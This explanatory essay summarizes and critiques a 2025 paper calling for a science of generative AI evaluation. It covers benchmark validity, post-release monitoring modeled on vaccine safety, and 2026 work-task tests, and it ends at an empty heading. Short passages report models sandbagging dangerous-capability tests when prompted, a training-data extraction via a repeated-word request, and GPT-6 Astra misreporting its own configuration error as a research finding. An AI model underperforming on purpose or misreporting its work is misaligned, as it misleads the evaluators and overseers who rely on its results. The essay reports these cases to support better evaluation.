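# "Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems" (2025): Its Argument and Recommendations

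## The paper, its authors and the problem it describes

Generative AI systems, of which chatbots are the best known, are programs that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request. Companies now sell them for use in medicine, law, teaching and programming, and some people turn to them for companionship. Evaluation means measuring how an AI system performs or what harm it does. *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) is a short position paper on the state of evaluation, with no new experiments. Its authors argue that the tests in common use do not show how generative AI performs once people depend on it, and that testing should mature into a science modeled on older safety fields such as medicine and aviation.

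### Publication and authors

The authors posted the paper on arXiv, a public server for research manuscripts, on 7 March 2025. The Bridge, the quarterly magazine of the US National Academy of Engineering, published it on 16 April in its spring issue, *AI: Promises and Risks*. The magazine goes to about 7,000 readers, including members of Congress, agency officials and engineering deans.

The first arXiv version has eleven authors. By the third, Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University was no longer an author, and the remaining ten thank him for comments. In the magazine version, Deep Ganguli of Anthropic also moves to the acknowledgements, which leaves nine authors. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind and Inioluwa Deborah Raji, a doctoral candidate at the University of California, Berkeley, are listed first and contributed equally. The others are Hanna Wallach (Microsoft Research), Margaret Mitchell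 (Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly shared AI models), Angelina Wang, Rishi Bommasani and Sanmi Koyejo (all Stanford), Olawale Salaudeen (MIT) and William Isaac (Google DeepMind). Four of the nine work for companies with a commercial stake in how others judge AI systems.

Wallach is the only one of the paper's nine authors from Microsoft. In 2022 she founded the company's Sociotechnical Alignment Center, which, according to Microsoft Research's *STAC* page, focuses on measuring the risks, capabilities and performance of AI systems. "Sociotechnical" means treating a system's effects as the joint product of the technology, its users and its setting. Microsoft Research lists none of the other eight authors among the center's members. A separate paper by Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), *Position*, comes closer to being the center's own statement. They treat the evaluation of generative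 AI as a measurement problem of the kind social scientists face, and propose a four-level framework for it.

The magazine's guest editors choose topics and authors, and independent experts then assess the articles. Isaac guest-edited this issue with Marian Croak of Google. Their introduction, *Guest Editors' Note* (Isaac and Croak, 2025), presents the article as a case for an urgent need. The article is best read as a reasoned case by well-placed people, and the Academy does not necessarily share its position.

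### The tests in use, and what makes a test good

The most common test of a language model is the static benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, run the same way on every model. GSM8K, a typical example, consists of grade-school mathematics word problems, and an answer counts as right only if it exactly matches the stored answer. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) uses GSM8K to distinguish three parts of a benchmark: the ability its makers want to measure (here, multi-step mathematical reasoning), the task that stands in for that ability, and the metric that turns answers into a number. Developers like benchmarks because they are fairly cheap and quick, and because they can run them repeatedly while developing a model.

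In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system misbehave in order to find its faults. In an audit, examiners, often outsiders, check one system against a standard or investigate a suspicion about it. Both can examine a single product in more depth than a benchmark can, but their results are harder to compare because teams with different skills and amounts of time will find different faults.

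The usefulness of a test result depends on the test's reliability (how consistently repeated measurements give the same result), construct validity (how well the test measures the concept it is said to measure) and external validity (how well the result holds outside the test conditions).

A test can be reliable and still measure the wrong thing. Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, retell the case of a program that seemed to detect collapsed lungs in X-rays with high accuracy. Many of the X-rays of collapsed lungs also showed a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and the program was responding to the drain. When researchers removed those images, its performance fell by more than 20%. Failures of external validity are harder to notice. A model may genuinely pass the bar exam and still be unable to do a lawyer's daily work,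 which does not consist of answering exam questions.

### Where the scores go

Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) credit benchmarks and public rankings with getting researchers to pursue shared goals, but they object to how people have since used the scores. AI companies cite them when deciding to release a model and when advertising it. The scores also appear in purchasing guidelines and policy debates, and Eriksson and colleagues point out that the EU AI Act gives benchmarks a role in deciding which general-purpose models carry "systemic risk". These decisions all concern how a product will behave among its users, but static benchmarks provide no evidence about users.

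As evidence of a problem, Weidinger and colleagues list failures of released products: medical misinformation, false legal references, tutoring tools that failed pupils, and chatbots that behaved inappropriately or fostered an unhealthy emotional dependence. Most of these cases come from press reports. They show that developers released systems without knowing well how they would behave, but not that better tests would have caught the faults. One of the failures did come to light through a benchmark, when Stanford researchers put a set of test queries to AI tools for legal research and found invented material in at least one answer in six. Benchmarks designed for a specific job can therefore find real problems, and Weidinger and colleagues mainly criticize more general ones.

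### The objection to "general" benchmarks

That dispute goes back to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021). The title refers to a 1974 Sesame Street storybook in which the puppet Grover visits a museum that supposedly holds everything in the world. Its rooms are arbitrary, with one just for carrots, and a door marked "Everything Else" leads back outside. The paper argues that tests of "language understanding" or "visual understanding" have the same flaw as the museum. Any dataset is finite, and particular people chose its contents for particular reasons, so no dataset can represent an ability that has no limits.

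Benchmarks began in the 1980s, when researchers at IBM and at DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed a format in which competitors worked from the same public data and a referee scored their programs. They used it for speech recognition and machine translation, where scores were meaningful because the test was close to the job people wanted done. According to the paper, the trouble started when researchers applied the same format to abilities that weren't tied to a particular job.

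Raji and colleagues discuss two well-known tests, GLUE and ImageNet. The makers of GLUE, a test of "general language understanding", informally asked colleagues for ideas and received 30 proposals. They dropped those with licensing problems or awkward formats, and those on which models already did too well, which left eight or nine tasks, all in English. ImageNet, the standard test for recognizing objects in pictures, took its categories from a dictionary-like database made for another purpose. In its 2011 version, 45% of the images came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. These choices are defensible in a research tool, but in January 2021 Microsoft announced that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, and that this "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

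The 2021 paper recommends using benchmarks only for concrete, well-defined tasks and studying broader abilities by other means. Making the general benchmarks larger would not help.

This argument is a stronger objection to the label than to the scores. Eriksson and colleagues report a study by Ren and others, who found that scores on many widely used safety benchmarks closely track models' general capability. If scores on such different tests rise and fall together, the tests probably measure something broad, even though none of them contains "everything". The finding is a problem for safety testing because a developer could present a model that has merely become more capable as one that has become safer.

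### How widespread the problems are

Eriksson and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre gathered about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 whose main subject is the shortcomings of benchmarks, and sorted the criticisms into nine groups. More than half of the publications date from 2023 or later. The critics come from fields including computer science, linguistics, economics, philosophy and sociology. Some of their criticisms are technical, such as poor documentation of test data. Others concern money and prestige. For example, companies use high scores in marketing, and a benchmark can become the standard simply because a popular model was tested on it first.

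Several of these problems concern gaming. In 2023 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on problems from a programming contest website. It regularly solved easy problems added to the site before 5 September 2021, but none of the easy ones added later. The older problems and their solutions were probably in its training data. The review concludes that benchmarks are currently ill-suited to be the only or main basis for the assurances that policymakers want from them.

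The reviewers set out to collect criticism, so their work shows how many kinds of fault critics have found but not how common each one is. Bean and colleagues measured how common some of them are. Their team of 29 experts read 445 papers from leading conferences, each introducing a benchmark for language models. Of the papers that defined what they were measuring, 47.8% used a contested definition. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and only 16% of the papers applied any statistical test or estimate of uncertainty when comparing results. However, 53.4% offered some evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. Classifying the papers took judgment, and agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). Even so, differences in judgment are unlikely to explain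 a figure as low as the 16% for statistical methods.

The case against red teaming and audits has less support. Weidinger and colleagues dismiss both in a few sentences with two citations, arguing that they do not allow systematic assessment and that case-by-case audits rarely scale. The 2025 review does not cover human-led testing, and in 2021 Raji and colleagues had recommended audits and adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) as alternatives to general benchmarks. These views are compatible, since a method may be good at finding faults in one system and poor at comparing many. But a reader who accepts everything in the literature on benchmarks still has little reason to think badly of audits.

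### What a science would require

Weidinger and colleagues argue that for evaluation to become a science, researchers would need falsifiable theories about what they study. They would also need measurement instruments, such as benchmarks or surveys, that give consistent results and whose findings hold outside the laboratory. They would have to improve those instruments over time and learn something new in the process. Currently, developers instead produce static benchmarks quickly, expecting each to become much less useful within months. Weidinger and colleagues list theory first but say little more about it, and their recommendations deal with instruments and institutions.

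Generative AI is also harder to test than earlier products because its makers design it to be open-ended and leave users to decide what it is for. Someone testing brakes knows what they should do, whereas someone testing a chatbot has to choose among countless uses and may be tempted to test for something as vague as "general intelligence". The authors admit that people also put computers and medicines to unplanned uses, so the difference is one of degree.

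The same request can also produce different answers, partly because a model ordinarily picks each word with some randomness, and partly because of unknown factors in the training data. One run is therefore only a sample. If a system gives a dangerous answer to a certain question once in 1,000 tries, there is about a 90% chance that 100 test runs will all look safe (0.999 to the power of 100). Yet if ten million users each asked that question once, they would receive around 10,000 dangerous answers. In a study of 24 leading benchmarks that Eriksson and colleagues cite, at most ten came with repeated runs or a report of statistical significance. Such variation is new to software engineers, who can usually trace a fault to a design choice, but it is more familiar in medicine, where the same drug affects patients differently.

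Long social interaction is also hard to evaluate. People return to a chatbot for months and may come to feel that they have a relationship with it. Any harm from that can build up slowly, in ways that a test made of single questions cannot detect.

Weidinger and colleagues conclude from these difficulties that evaluators should take a behavioral approach, treating the system as a black box and recording what it does in different real settings. If nobody can reliably predict a system's behavior from its training data and design, it makes sense to observe the behavior directly. These observations can also help connect technical tests of a model with studies of its effects on society.

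One weakness of the approach, which the paper does not discuss, is that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which researchers prompted leading models to do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities, and the models did so while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones. A developer who wanted to escape regulation could do the same. Rare faults can also stay hidden for a long time. In 2023 another team found that ChatGPT would output several megabytes of its training data when told to repeat the word "poem" forever, a request few testers would have thought to try. Observing models in real use would help with rare faults, but only after people are already using the product.

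Weidinger and colleagues make three recommendations: evaluators should measure what matters in real use, they should keep refining what they measure and how, and governments, companies and researchers should fund the institutions and shared tools this work needs.

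## Measuring performance in real use, before and after release

Measuring what matters in real use can begin before a product is released. Weidinger and colleagues describe a sequence that medicine and aviation already follow. Developers test in stages before release, when faults are cheaper to fix and endanger fewer people. After release, doctors, regulators and manufacturers watch for harms the tests missed, and their findings shape the next round of tests.

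Engineers simulate an aircraft before anyone flies it, and drug companies complete laboratory studies before they give a new medicine to volunteers. Monitoring continues after release because even a large trial reveals little about the kinds of patients it did not include, or about unplanned uses that doctors later find for the drug.

### Heart inflammation after vaccination

The paper's main example of monitoring is the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), a US database of reported health problems that follow a vaccination, whatever their cause. A typical entry gives the patient's age, sex and state, the vaccine, the symptoms and any test results. Pareek, Sessa and colleagues (2023), in *Myocarditis and pericarditis in individuals exposed to the Ad26.COV2.S, BNT162b2 mRNA*, reprint one from a parent in California whose 17-year-old son had gone to hospital with pressure in his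 chest a couple of days after his second dose. The system depends heavily on voluntary reports. Patients have no duty to report, although Weidinger and colleagues write that patients, health providers and manufacturers must all do so.

The United States authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 in December 2020. According to *Clinical Presentation and Outcomes of Myocarditis Post mRNA Vaccination*, the trials that established their efficacy reported no myocarditis (inflammation of the heart muscle), but they could easily have missed it. A later VAERS study cited there found the highest rate among boys aged 12 to 17, at about 6 reported cases of myocarditis or pericarditis (inflammation of the sac around the heart) per 100,000 second doses. At that rate, a trial would need to give both doses to about 50,000 boys of that age to have a 95% chance of seeing even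 one case.

*Myocardial infarction or myocarditis?* records that VAERS held 1,226 reports of myocarditis by 11 June 2021, after about 296 million doses of the two vaccines. According to *Symptomatic Myocarditis Post COVID-19 Vaccination*, 79% of the cases were in men and boys, the median age was 24, and 67% of the cases followed a second dose. The overall rate was about 4 reports per million doses, but the rate among teenage boys after their second dose was roughly fifteen times as high. Weidinger and colleagues say that the discovery led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17, but they do not say whether the size or the timing of the doses changed.

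Voluntary reports cannot give the incidence of a side effect, because nobody knows how many cases went unreported. The reports also need checking. When Pareek and colleagues went through 2,159 reports of myocarditis or pericarditis after three COVID-19 vaccines, they found 307 duplicates and one patient who had apparently not received the vaccine. Laboratory tests or imaging supported the diagnosis in only 55% of the cases.

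The reports also cannot establish causation. Even without vaccination, doctors diagnose myocarditis in 10 to 20 people per 100,000 each year. At that rate, about 570 to 1,140 cases would occur by coincidence within a week of vaccination across those 296 million doses, so the total of 1,226 reports is weak evidence of a causal link. The pattern was more suspicious, because cases clustered among young men and within a few days after the second dose. Pareek and colleagues judged a causal link likely but unproven.

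The first reports of myocarditis after these vaccines came from Israel in April 2021, not from VAERS. *Disentangling a Thorny Issue* reports that the European Medicines Agency began reviewing cases from Israel and Europe that same month, and that Israel's health ministry recorded 136 definite or probable cases between December 2020 and May 2021. *Machine learning-assisted mRNA vaccine pharmacovigilance*, a review of vaccine monitoring, credits Israel's national system with identifying the risk quickly and contrasts it with voluntary systems, where delays and under-reporting are common. According to that review, the US study that Weidinger and colleagues cite for the discovery confirmed a higher-than-expected rate using VAERS and the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on patients' health records. Weidinger and colleagues' statement that VAERS "facilitated" the discovery is fair if they mean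 that it helped US officials confirm the risk and see who faced most of it.

An AI equivalent of VAERS, the US system for reporting adverse events after vaccination, would need usage data as well as incident reports. Public databases of AI incidents already exist. But a hundred reports of dangerous medical advice from a chatbot would be alarming after a thousand medical conversations and much less so after a billion, and usually only the developer knows how many conversations there were.

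Monitoring can also improve the tests that come before release. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of MAUDE, the US Food and Drug Administration's database of incidents with medical devices. Researchers used it to find failures linked to patients' race, and those findings informed guidance on including a more representative mix of people in device trials.

### Three layers of evaluation

Evaluators of generative AI first have to decide where to look for harm, whereas a vaccine has one purpose and doctors know roughly which organs to watch. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) divide evaluation into three layers, each covering more of the setting in which a system is used.

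The capability layer, where most benchmarks belong, covers the AI system itself, including its outputs, training data and any filters. Evaluators might check whether an image generator reproduces stereotypes, how much worse a model performs in some languages than in others, or how much energy it uses to produce an answer.

At the human interaction layer, researchers study whether the system works for the people who use it, which groups it serves badly and how it affects its users. Some of this work takes place in hospitals or police units where people already use AI. Other studies are controlled experiments, for example on whether users come to rely too much on a system.

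The systemic impact layer concerns society, the economy and the natural environment. Here evaluators go beyond the first layer's energy figure to examine a particular data center, its local power grid and the water it uses for cooling. Some effects appear only at this scale. For example, if millions of people write with the same system, their ideas may grow more alike even though no single conversation looks harmful.

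The framework comes from safety engineering. Engineers in hazardous industries used to judge a system's safety by examining each component separately and adding up the results. That method fails when people and software can interact in many ways, because an accident can happen even when every part works as designed.

Each layer can be studied before or after release. Researchers can study over-reliance with volunteers before a product goes on sale, and can keep testing its capabilities for years afterwards. Systemic impact is the hardest to study early, so evaluators often have to rely on forecasts or on experience with similar technologies.

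Evidence on long-term use is especially scarce. The 2023 framework paper cites a 1980 experiment to show that some effects take time to appear, describing it as one in which repeated exposure to "AI content" made that content more persuasive, up to a point. Participants in 1980 could not have been reading output from anything like a modern chatbot. In their 2025 paper, Weidinger and colleagues call for more long-term studies of sustained, personalized use.

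### How many evaluations look beyond the model

Weidinger and colleagues claim that evaluators neglect real use. As evidence, they write that by December 2023, less than 6% of generative AI evaluations accounted for interaction between people and AI, and less than 10% considered "broader contextual factors".

Both figures come from a review by Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*. Its 16 authors, all at Google DeepMind, include Weidinger and William Isaac, so the position paper is partly citing its own authors. The team searched academic databases, the websites of policy organizations and the documents that AI companies publish with their models, and asked other researchers to send evaluations the team had missed. They included work in English from 1 January 2018 to 15 December 2023 if someone had applied the evaluation to a generative AI system.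 They found more than 200 safety evaluations and sorted them by type of risk, by medium (text, images, sound or video) and by the three layers.

The review identifies three gaps:

- **Medium.** Most of the evaluations covered only text. Four dealt with audio and none with video, although systems that generate convincing speech and music already existed.
- **Risk.** Some kinds of harm had few evaluations or none, among them malicious use and threats to people's autonomy. Coverage could be narrow even where evaluations were plentiful. Of the 95 on stereotyping and toxic content, 23% measured bias by how a system links two genders with occupations.
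- **Context.** Most evaluations examined the model's outputs in isolation. Rauh and colleagues partly blame the source of many evaluations, which companies had published when announcing new models.

The position paper describes this data too broadly. Rauh and colleagues counted safety evaluations, but the paper refers to "generative AI evaluations" in general, a much larger group that includes tests of mathematics and programming. The second figure is also ambiguous. The natural reading is that under 6% of the evaluations belong to the human interaction layer and under 10% to systemic impact, but "broader contextual factors" could also mean everything beyond the model, including interaction. The review does not resolve this, because it describes both kinds of evaluation as rare without giving a percentage for either. The numbers are small on any reading: if the total was a little over 200,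 6% is about a dozen evaluations.

The count is also three years old. A more recent survey, by Bean and colleagues in 2025, found that few language-model benchmarks use complete real-world tasks, which is consistent with the count. But that survey covered only benchmarks, so it cannot show whether studies of users have become more common.

### Tests taken from real conversations and real jobs

In the last step of the sequence, experience after release improves the next tests. Weidinger and colleagues see "some promise" for this step in two projects that start from real conversations. Anthropic's Clio uses a language model to summarize conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, and group similar ones, so analysts can see what people use Claude for without reading individual chats. WildBench, from the Allen Institute for AI, is a benchmark of difficult requests that people sent to chatbots.

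Conversation logs and WildBench both make tests more realistic, within limits. Logs show what people asked, but seldom what they did with the answer. A user who copies a wrong dose from a chatbot and one who notices the mistake may leave identical records. WildBench uses real requests, but the people who wrote them can't object to the answers or ask follow-up questions, so it remains a test of capability.

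More recent tests use tasks from paid work. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks that its own staff do, such as designing graphics and drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a list of requirements that a human employee would have to meet, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could hand the task over to AI (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The two highest-scoring models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%.

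The models may have met the easier requirements, so that score did not mean they had done 65% of the job. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, and 22% of the runs produced no answer as a result. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. Anyone using the work would have had to notice the mistake and redo the analysis.

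In November, Epoch published results for newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026). None of the six models tested met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. Someone who looked only at the index would have learned that these two models were ahead of the rest, but not that both fell short of the employee standard.

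A high rank on a benchmark index therefore doesn't guarantee that a model can do a particular job to a professional standard. A model that leads overall may also be weak at some kinds of work. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested models on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design, and ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though they considered it poor at software engineering. An overall score can also hide strengths that the benchmarks themselves detect. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, split the index by subject for the previous pair of models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1. GPT-6 Astra scored higher overall, 166 to 164, but trailed by three points in software. An employer would learn most from a trial on its own tasks.

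Even such a trial covers only part of what Weidinger and colleagues want. Epoch's models worked alone, and Epoch compared their output with a standard for people. To study the human interaction layer, Epoch would also have to measure how employees perform when they use the model, including how long they spend finding and correcting its mistakes.

### Whether field studies are too slow

An obvious objection to measuring performance in real use is that AI companies replace their models within months. Epoch's October results covered Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, and both had successors by mid-November. A study that followed users for a year would describe a product that had since changed several times. A benchmark, despite its faults, can produce a score on the day a model comes out.

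Realistic tests need not take a year. Epoch graded the work by hand and still published two rounds less than a month apart. Preparing the tasks and the scoring takes effort, but evaluators can reuse them for the next model until the tasks become too easy. Epoch dropped a chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first attempt.

Monitoring can also continue after a release. The first reports of myocarditis came about four months after the US authorized the vaccines, early enough to change the advice while vaccination was still under way. That was a favorable case, though, because the vaccines stayed the same while doctors gathered the evidence, and half the reported cases after the mRNA vaccines began within three days of a dose. Emotional dependence on a chatbot may take months to develop, and the company may change the model more than once in that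 time. Investigators would need the developers' records of which version each person was using and when.

A long study can still be useful after its model has been replaced, because it can also produce knowledge about people. If users stop checking a system's answers after a few weeks without an obvious mistake, they may well do the same with its successor. Researchers would have to test whether such findings hold for the new model, but they could do so with a much shorter study.

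The objection is still right that a company or regulator deciding this month whether to release a model cannot wait for a year-long study of its users. It has to rely on evidence from earlier models, quick realistic tests and short user trials, and keep monitoring the model after release.

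## Refining what is measured and how

Lessons from released products help with the next model only if evaluators change their tests in response. Weidinger and colleagues recommend doing so continually. They distinguish the measurement target, the concept that evaluators want to measure, from the measurement instrument, the concrete means of measuring it. Sometimes a benchmark needs better questions, but these won't help if its makers have chosen the wrong thing to measure.

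### From driver error to crashworthiness

The paper uses car safety as an example of how what is measured can change. At first the industry blamed crashes on drivers, and the remedies were driving lessons, licenses and laws against drunk driving. Accidents kept rising, so attention turned to seatbelts and to how well a car's design protects the people inside, which became known as "crashworthiness". The concept made manufacturers partly responsible for injuries. In 1968 a US appeals court ruled, in a case against General Motors, that carmakers must take reasonable care to design cars that protect people in a collision.

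European regulators later expanded their safety goals to include protecting pedestrians and cyclists. A car can protect its passengers well and still be deadly to someone it hits. A dummy in the driver's seat cannot measure that danger, so testing laboratories now fire head- and leg-shaped weights at the hood and bumper.

Regulators could learn from accident records how many pedestrians died, but including those deaths in a car's safety rating was a decision about whom carmakers should protect. AI evaluators face similar decisions, such as whether to call a chatbot "safe" if it does its user no harm, or only if it also refuses to help the user harm somebody else.

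### How physicists came to trust thermometers

The paper uses the thermometer as its example of a changing instrument. Early thermometers relied on the assumption that the liquid inside expands evenly as it warms, but different liquids gave different readings. If a mercury thermometer and an alcohol thermometer both read 0 in freezing water and 100 in boiling water, the alcohol thermometer reads only about 44 when the mercury one reads 50. A physicist could not have found out which was right without already knowing the true temperature.

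In 1772 Jean-André De Luc, a physicist from Geneva, mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points, assuming the mixture must be at 50 degrees. Mercury thermometers read closest to that, but the assumption rested on an uncertain theory of heat. In the 1840s the French physicist Victor Regnault tested only whether thermometers of the same type agreed with one another. Mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass disagreed at high temperatures. Air thermometers agreed closely, even when Regnault varied the density of the air.

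Weidinger and colleagues reduce this history to the need for "a reliable liquid indicator", although the most reliable substance turned out to be a gas. They rightly connect the Celsius scale with changes of matter, such as freezing and boiling. They are partly right to connect Fahrenheit with the human body, because body heat was one of that scale's three fixed points. But they are wrong to connect Kelvin with quantum mechanics. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, proposed an absolute scale in 1848, half a century before quantum theory, and derived it from the theory of heat engines. His scale did not depend on any particular substance, so physicists could use it to work out how far off even air thermometers were. The Kelvin scale would have been a better example for their argument, because a theory helped correct the instruments.

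Because every method of measurement has flaws, Weidinger and colleagues also recommend triangulation, which means comparing results from different methods. A result is more likely to be right if methods with different weaknesses agree on it, but agreement means much less if the methods share a weakness. For example, two benchmarks built from the same published exam would both give high scores to a model that had memorized the exam. Measures of different things should also give different results, and the safety benchmarks whose scores closely track general capability fail this check.

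### From a vague idea to a number

Most concepts in AI evaluation are vaguer than temperature. Wallach and colleagues adapt a framework from political science that has four levels:

1. The background concept is everything people mean by a term, including meanings that conflict.
2. The systematized concept is an explicit definition that connects the term to things people can observe.
3. The measurement instruments are the procedures for measuring it, such as guidelines for human annotators, a classifier or a scoring rule.
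4. The measurements are the results for particular instances, such as individual answers from a chatbot.

Suppose evaluators want to measure how much a chatbot demeans social groups. They first choose the groups and define "demeaning", then use research on language to find observable signs, such as comparing a group to animals, objects or a disease. The systematized concept could be the number of such comparisons in an answer. To build the instrument, the evaluators decide who will count them. Linguists are good at spotting the patterns, members of the groups bring their own experience, and crowdworkers are cheapest but need more training.

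Separating the definition from the instrument makes faults easier to locate. If a colleague points out that the list of patterns leaves out common slurs, the definition needs work, and hiring better annotators would not help. The separation also lets more people take part. An advocacy group need not understand the software to object to a definition that ignores disabled people.

Weidinger and colleagues use misinformation as an example and split it into three parts: whether a system's statements are accurate, whether people believe them, and how they spread. These parts match the three layers of evaluation, which cover the AI system, its users and society. An evaluator could systematize the concept as "false medical statements that readers believe and pass on" and measure it with a fact-check of sample answers, an experiment with readers and a study of what people share.

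A hypothetical example shows why all three parts matter. If 4% of answers are false, readers believe half of the false ones, and they pass on a tenth of those they believe, then one answer in 500 spreads a falsehood. If the developer halves the error rate, but the new model writes so convincingly that readers believe every false answer, one answer in 500 still spreads a falsehood. A test of accuracy alone would show a large improvement.

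Weidinger and colleagues use the word "triangulation" loosely to describe combining these measurements. The three studies measure different things, so their results cannot confirm one another. To triangulate accuracy, evaluators would need to measure it in a second way, such as by having doctors grade answers that an automated fact-checker has already graded.

In the paper's second example, monitoring might reveal that a model's code works but that users often misunderstand and misapply it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model writes 100 programs and 90 pass the benchmark's automated tests, but users misapply 30 of those 90. The benchmark score is 90%, but the success rate in practice is 60%. Only 80 of a rival model's 100 programs might pass, but if its code is so clear that users misapply just 5 of them, its success rate in practice is 75%. The benchmark would rank the first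 model higher even though the rival works better in practice.

The remedy is to add a legibility test before release. Evaluators could show programmers a piece of code and ask what it will do with a certain input. They would then need to compare the test results with what later monitoring finds. If users misapply clear and confusing programs equally often, the test isn't measuring what matters, and the evaluators have to look for another cause of the misuse.

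### How benchmark makers define and test

Bean and colleagues also looked at how carefully benchmark makers take these steps. They used keyword searches, a language model and human screening to narrow 46,114 papers to 445. In 78.2% of these, the makers defined what they wanted to measure. Nearly half of those definitions were contested, so only about 41% of all the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition.

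The benchmarks often used crude methods, and 81.3% relied at least partly on exact matching, the scoring method of GSM8K. About 39% took at least some of their questions from whatever data was easily available, while 17.1% picked at least some at random. Convenient questions can give misleading results. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with by hand, so a model's score on it does not predict how the model will handle larger numbers. Most benchmark makers also did little triangulation. Only 35.2% of the papers compared the benchmark with others that test something similar, and 31.2% compared it with a more realistic setting.

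Writing a good definition takes time, which is one reason people skip it. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (Agarwal, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a language model could help. The authors include Wallach, and all but one work at Microsoft Research. They tried two methods, both using OpenAI's o3 model. The first used a single prompt. In the second, one AI agent reviewed the literature, several more played a panel of experts, and two others wrote and criticized drafts.

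The researchers applied both methods to two concepts, hate-based rhetoric and digital empathy (roughly, how empathetic a chatbot seems to its users). For comparison, they took a definition of each concept from published research and converted it into the same format. One expert per concept scored the three definitions from 1 (worst) to 5 (best).

| Concept and quality scored | Single prompt | Several agents | Published research |
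|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-based rhetoric: clarity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: ease of measuring | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Hate-based rhetoric: fine distinctions | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Digital empathy: clarity | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: ease of measuring | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Digital empathy: fine distinctions | 3 | 4 | 1 |

The AI drafts matched or beat the published definitions in all but one comparison. This was an easy standard to meet, because the original researchers had not written their definitions for this purpose, and many of the AI drafts' own scores were poor. One draft defined "race/ethnicity" as references to groups by race and ethnicity. Another reduced emotional support to the presence of words such as "listen" and "understand". The elaborate method left a record that people can check of how the agents reached their definitions, but it did not reliably produce better ones.

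Agarwal and colleagues also applied the definitions to the same texts and measured how well the labels from one definition predicted those from another, on a scale where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no help. Scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.51 for hate-based rhetoric and from 0.12 to 0.32 for empathy. Two teams could therefore both report a chatbot's "empathy" after counting quite different things.

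Both experts were co-authors, and nobody tested whether the definitions led to better measurements. The study supports using AI to write a first draft that people then correct.

### When a benchmark wears out

SWE-bench, a programming test from 2023, has gone through several rounds of revision. Each problem is a real fault reported in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Some correct fixes failed those tests, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one. The company released the 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified, which became a standard measure for new models.

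OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, for two reasons. The first was that many problems were still faulty. Engineers audited 138 problems that o3 could not solve consistently and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. One problem's tests required a function name that its description never mentioned. The roughly 82 flawed problems make up 16% of the whole benchmark, well above Epoch AI's earlier estimate of 5–10% (*SWE-bench Verified*). If a model without inside knowledge failed all 82, it could score at most about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room for real improvement.

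The other reason was that models had seen some of the answers in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given only the problem's ID. OpenAI checked models from three companies, including its own, and found such leaks in all of them.

SWE-bench Verified was a refinement of SWE-bench, in which reviewers removed faulty problems but kept the same target. SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommended as the successor, is closer to a replacement. OpenAI found fewer and milder leaks in it, which is a good reason to switch, but it may not measure the same skill as the old test.

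In October 2026, the coding company Cognition launched FrontierCode 2.0, which grades a model's code on whether a project's maintainers would accept it. Code can pass every automated test and still be hard for others to read or maintain, so grading this way is close to what Weidinger and colleagues suggest in their legibility example. Anthropic reported in November that its Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in its comparison. Older models had scored around 80% on SWE-bench Verified, but the two benchmarks differ in their problems as well as their grading.

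A new benchmark therefore counts as progress in measurement if its makers can explain what was wrong with the old one and how results on the two relate. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts an existing benchmark report scores on both versions. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) asks that every leaderboard have an audit trail with audit results, any requirements hidden in the tests, checks for leaked answers and a second score on any cleaned-up subset. The second score would let readers see how much of a model's lead depended on faulty problems.

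### Hardt's case for rankings

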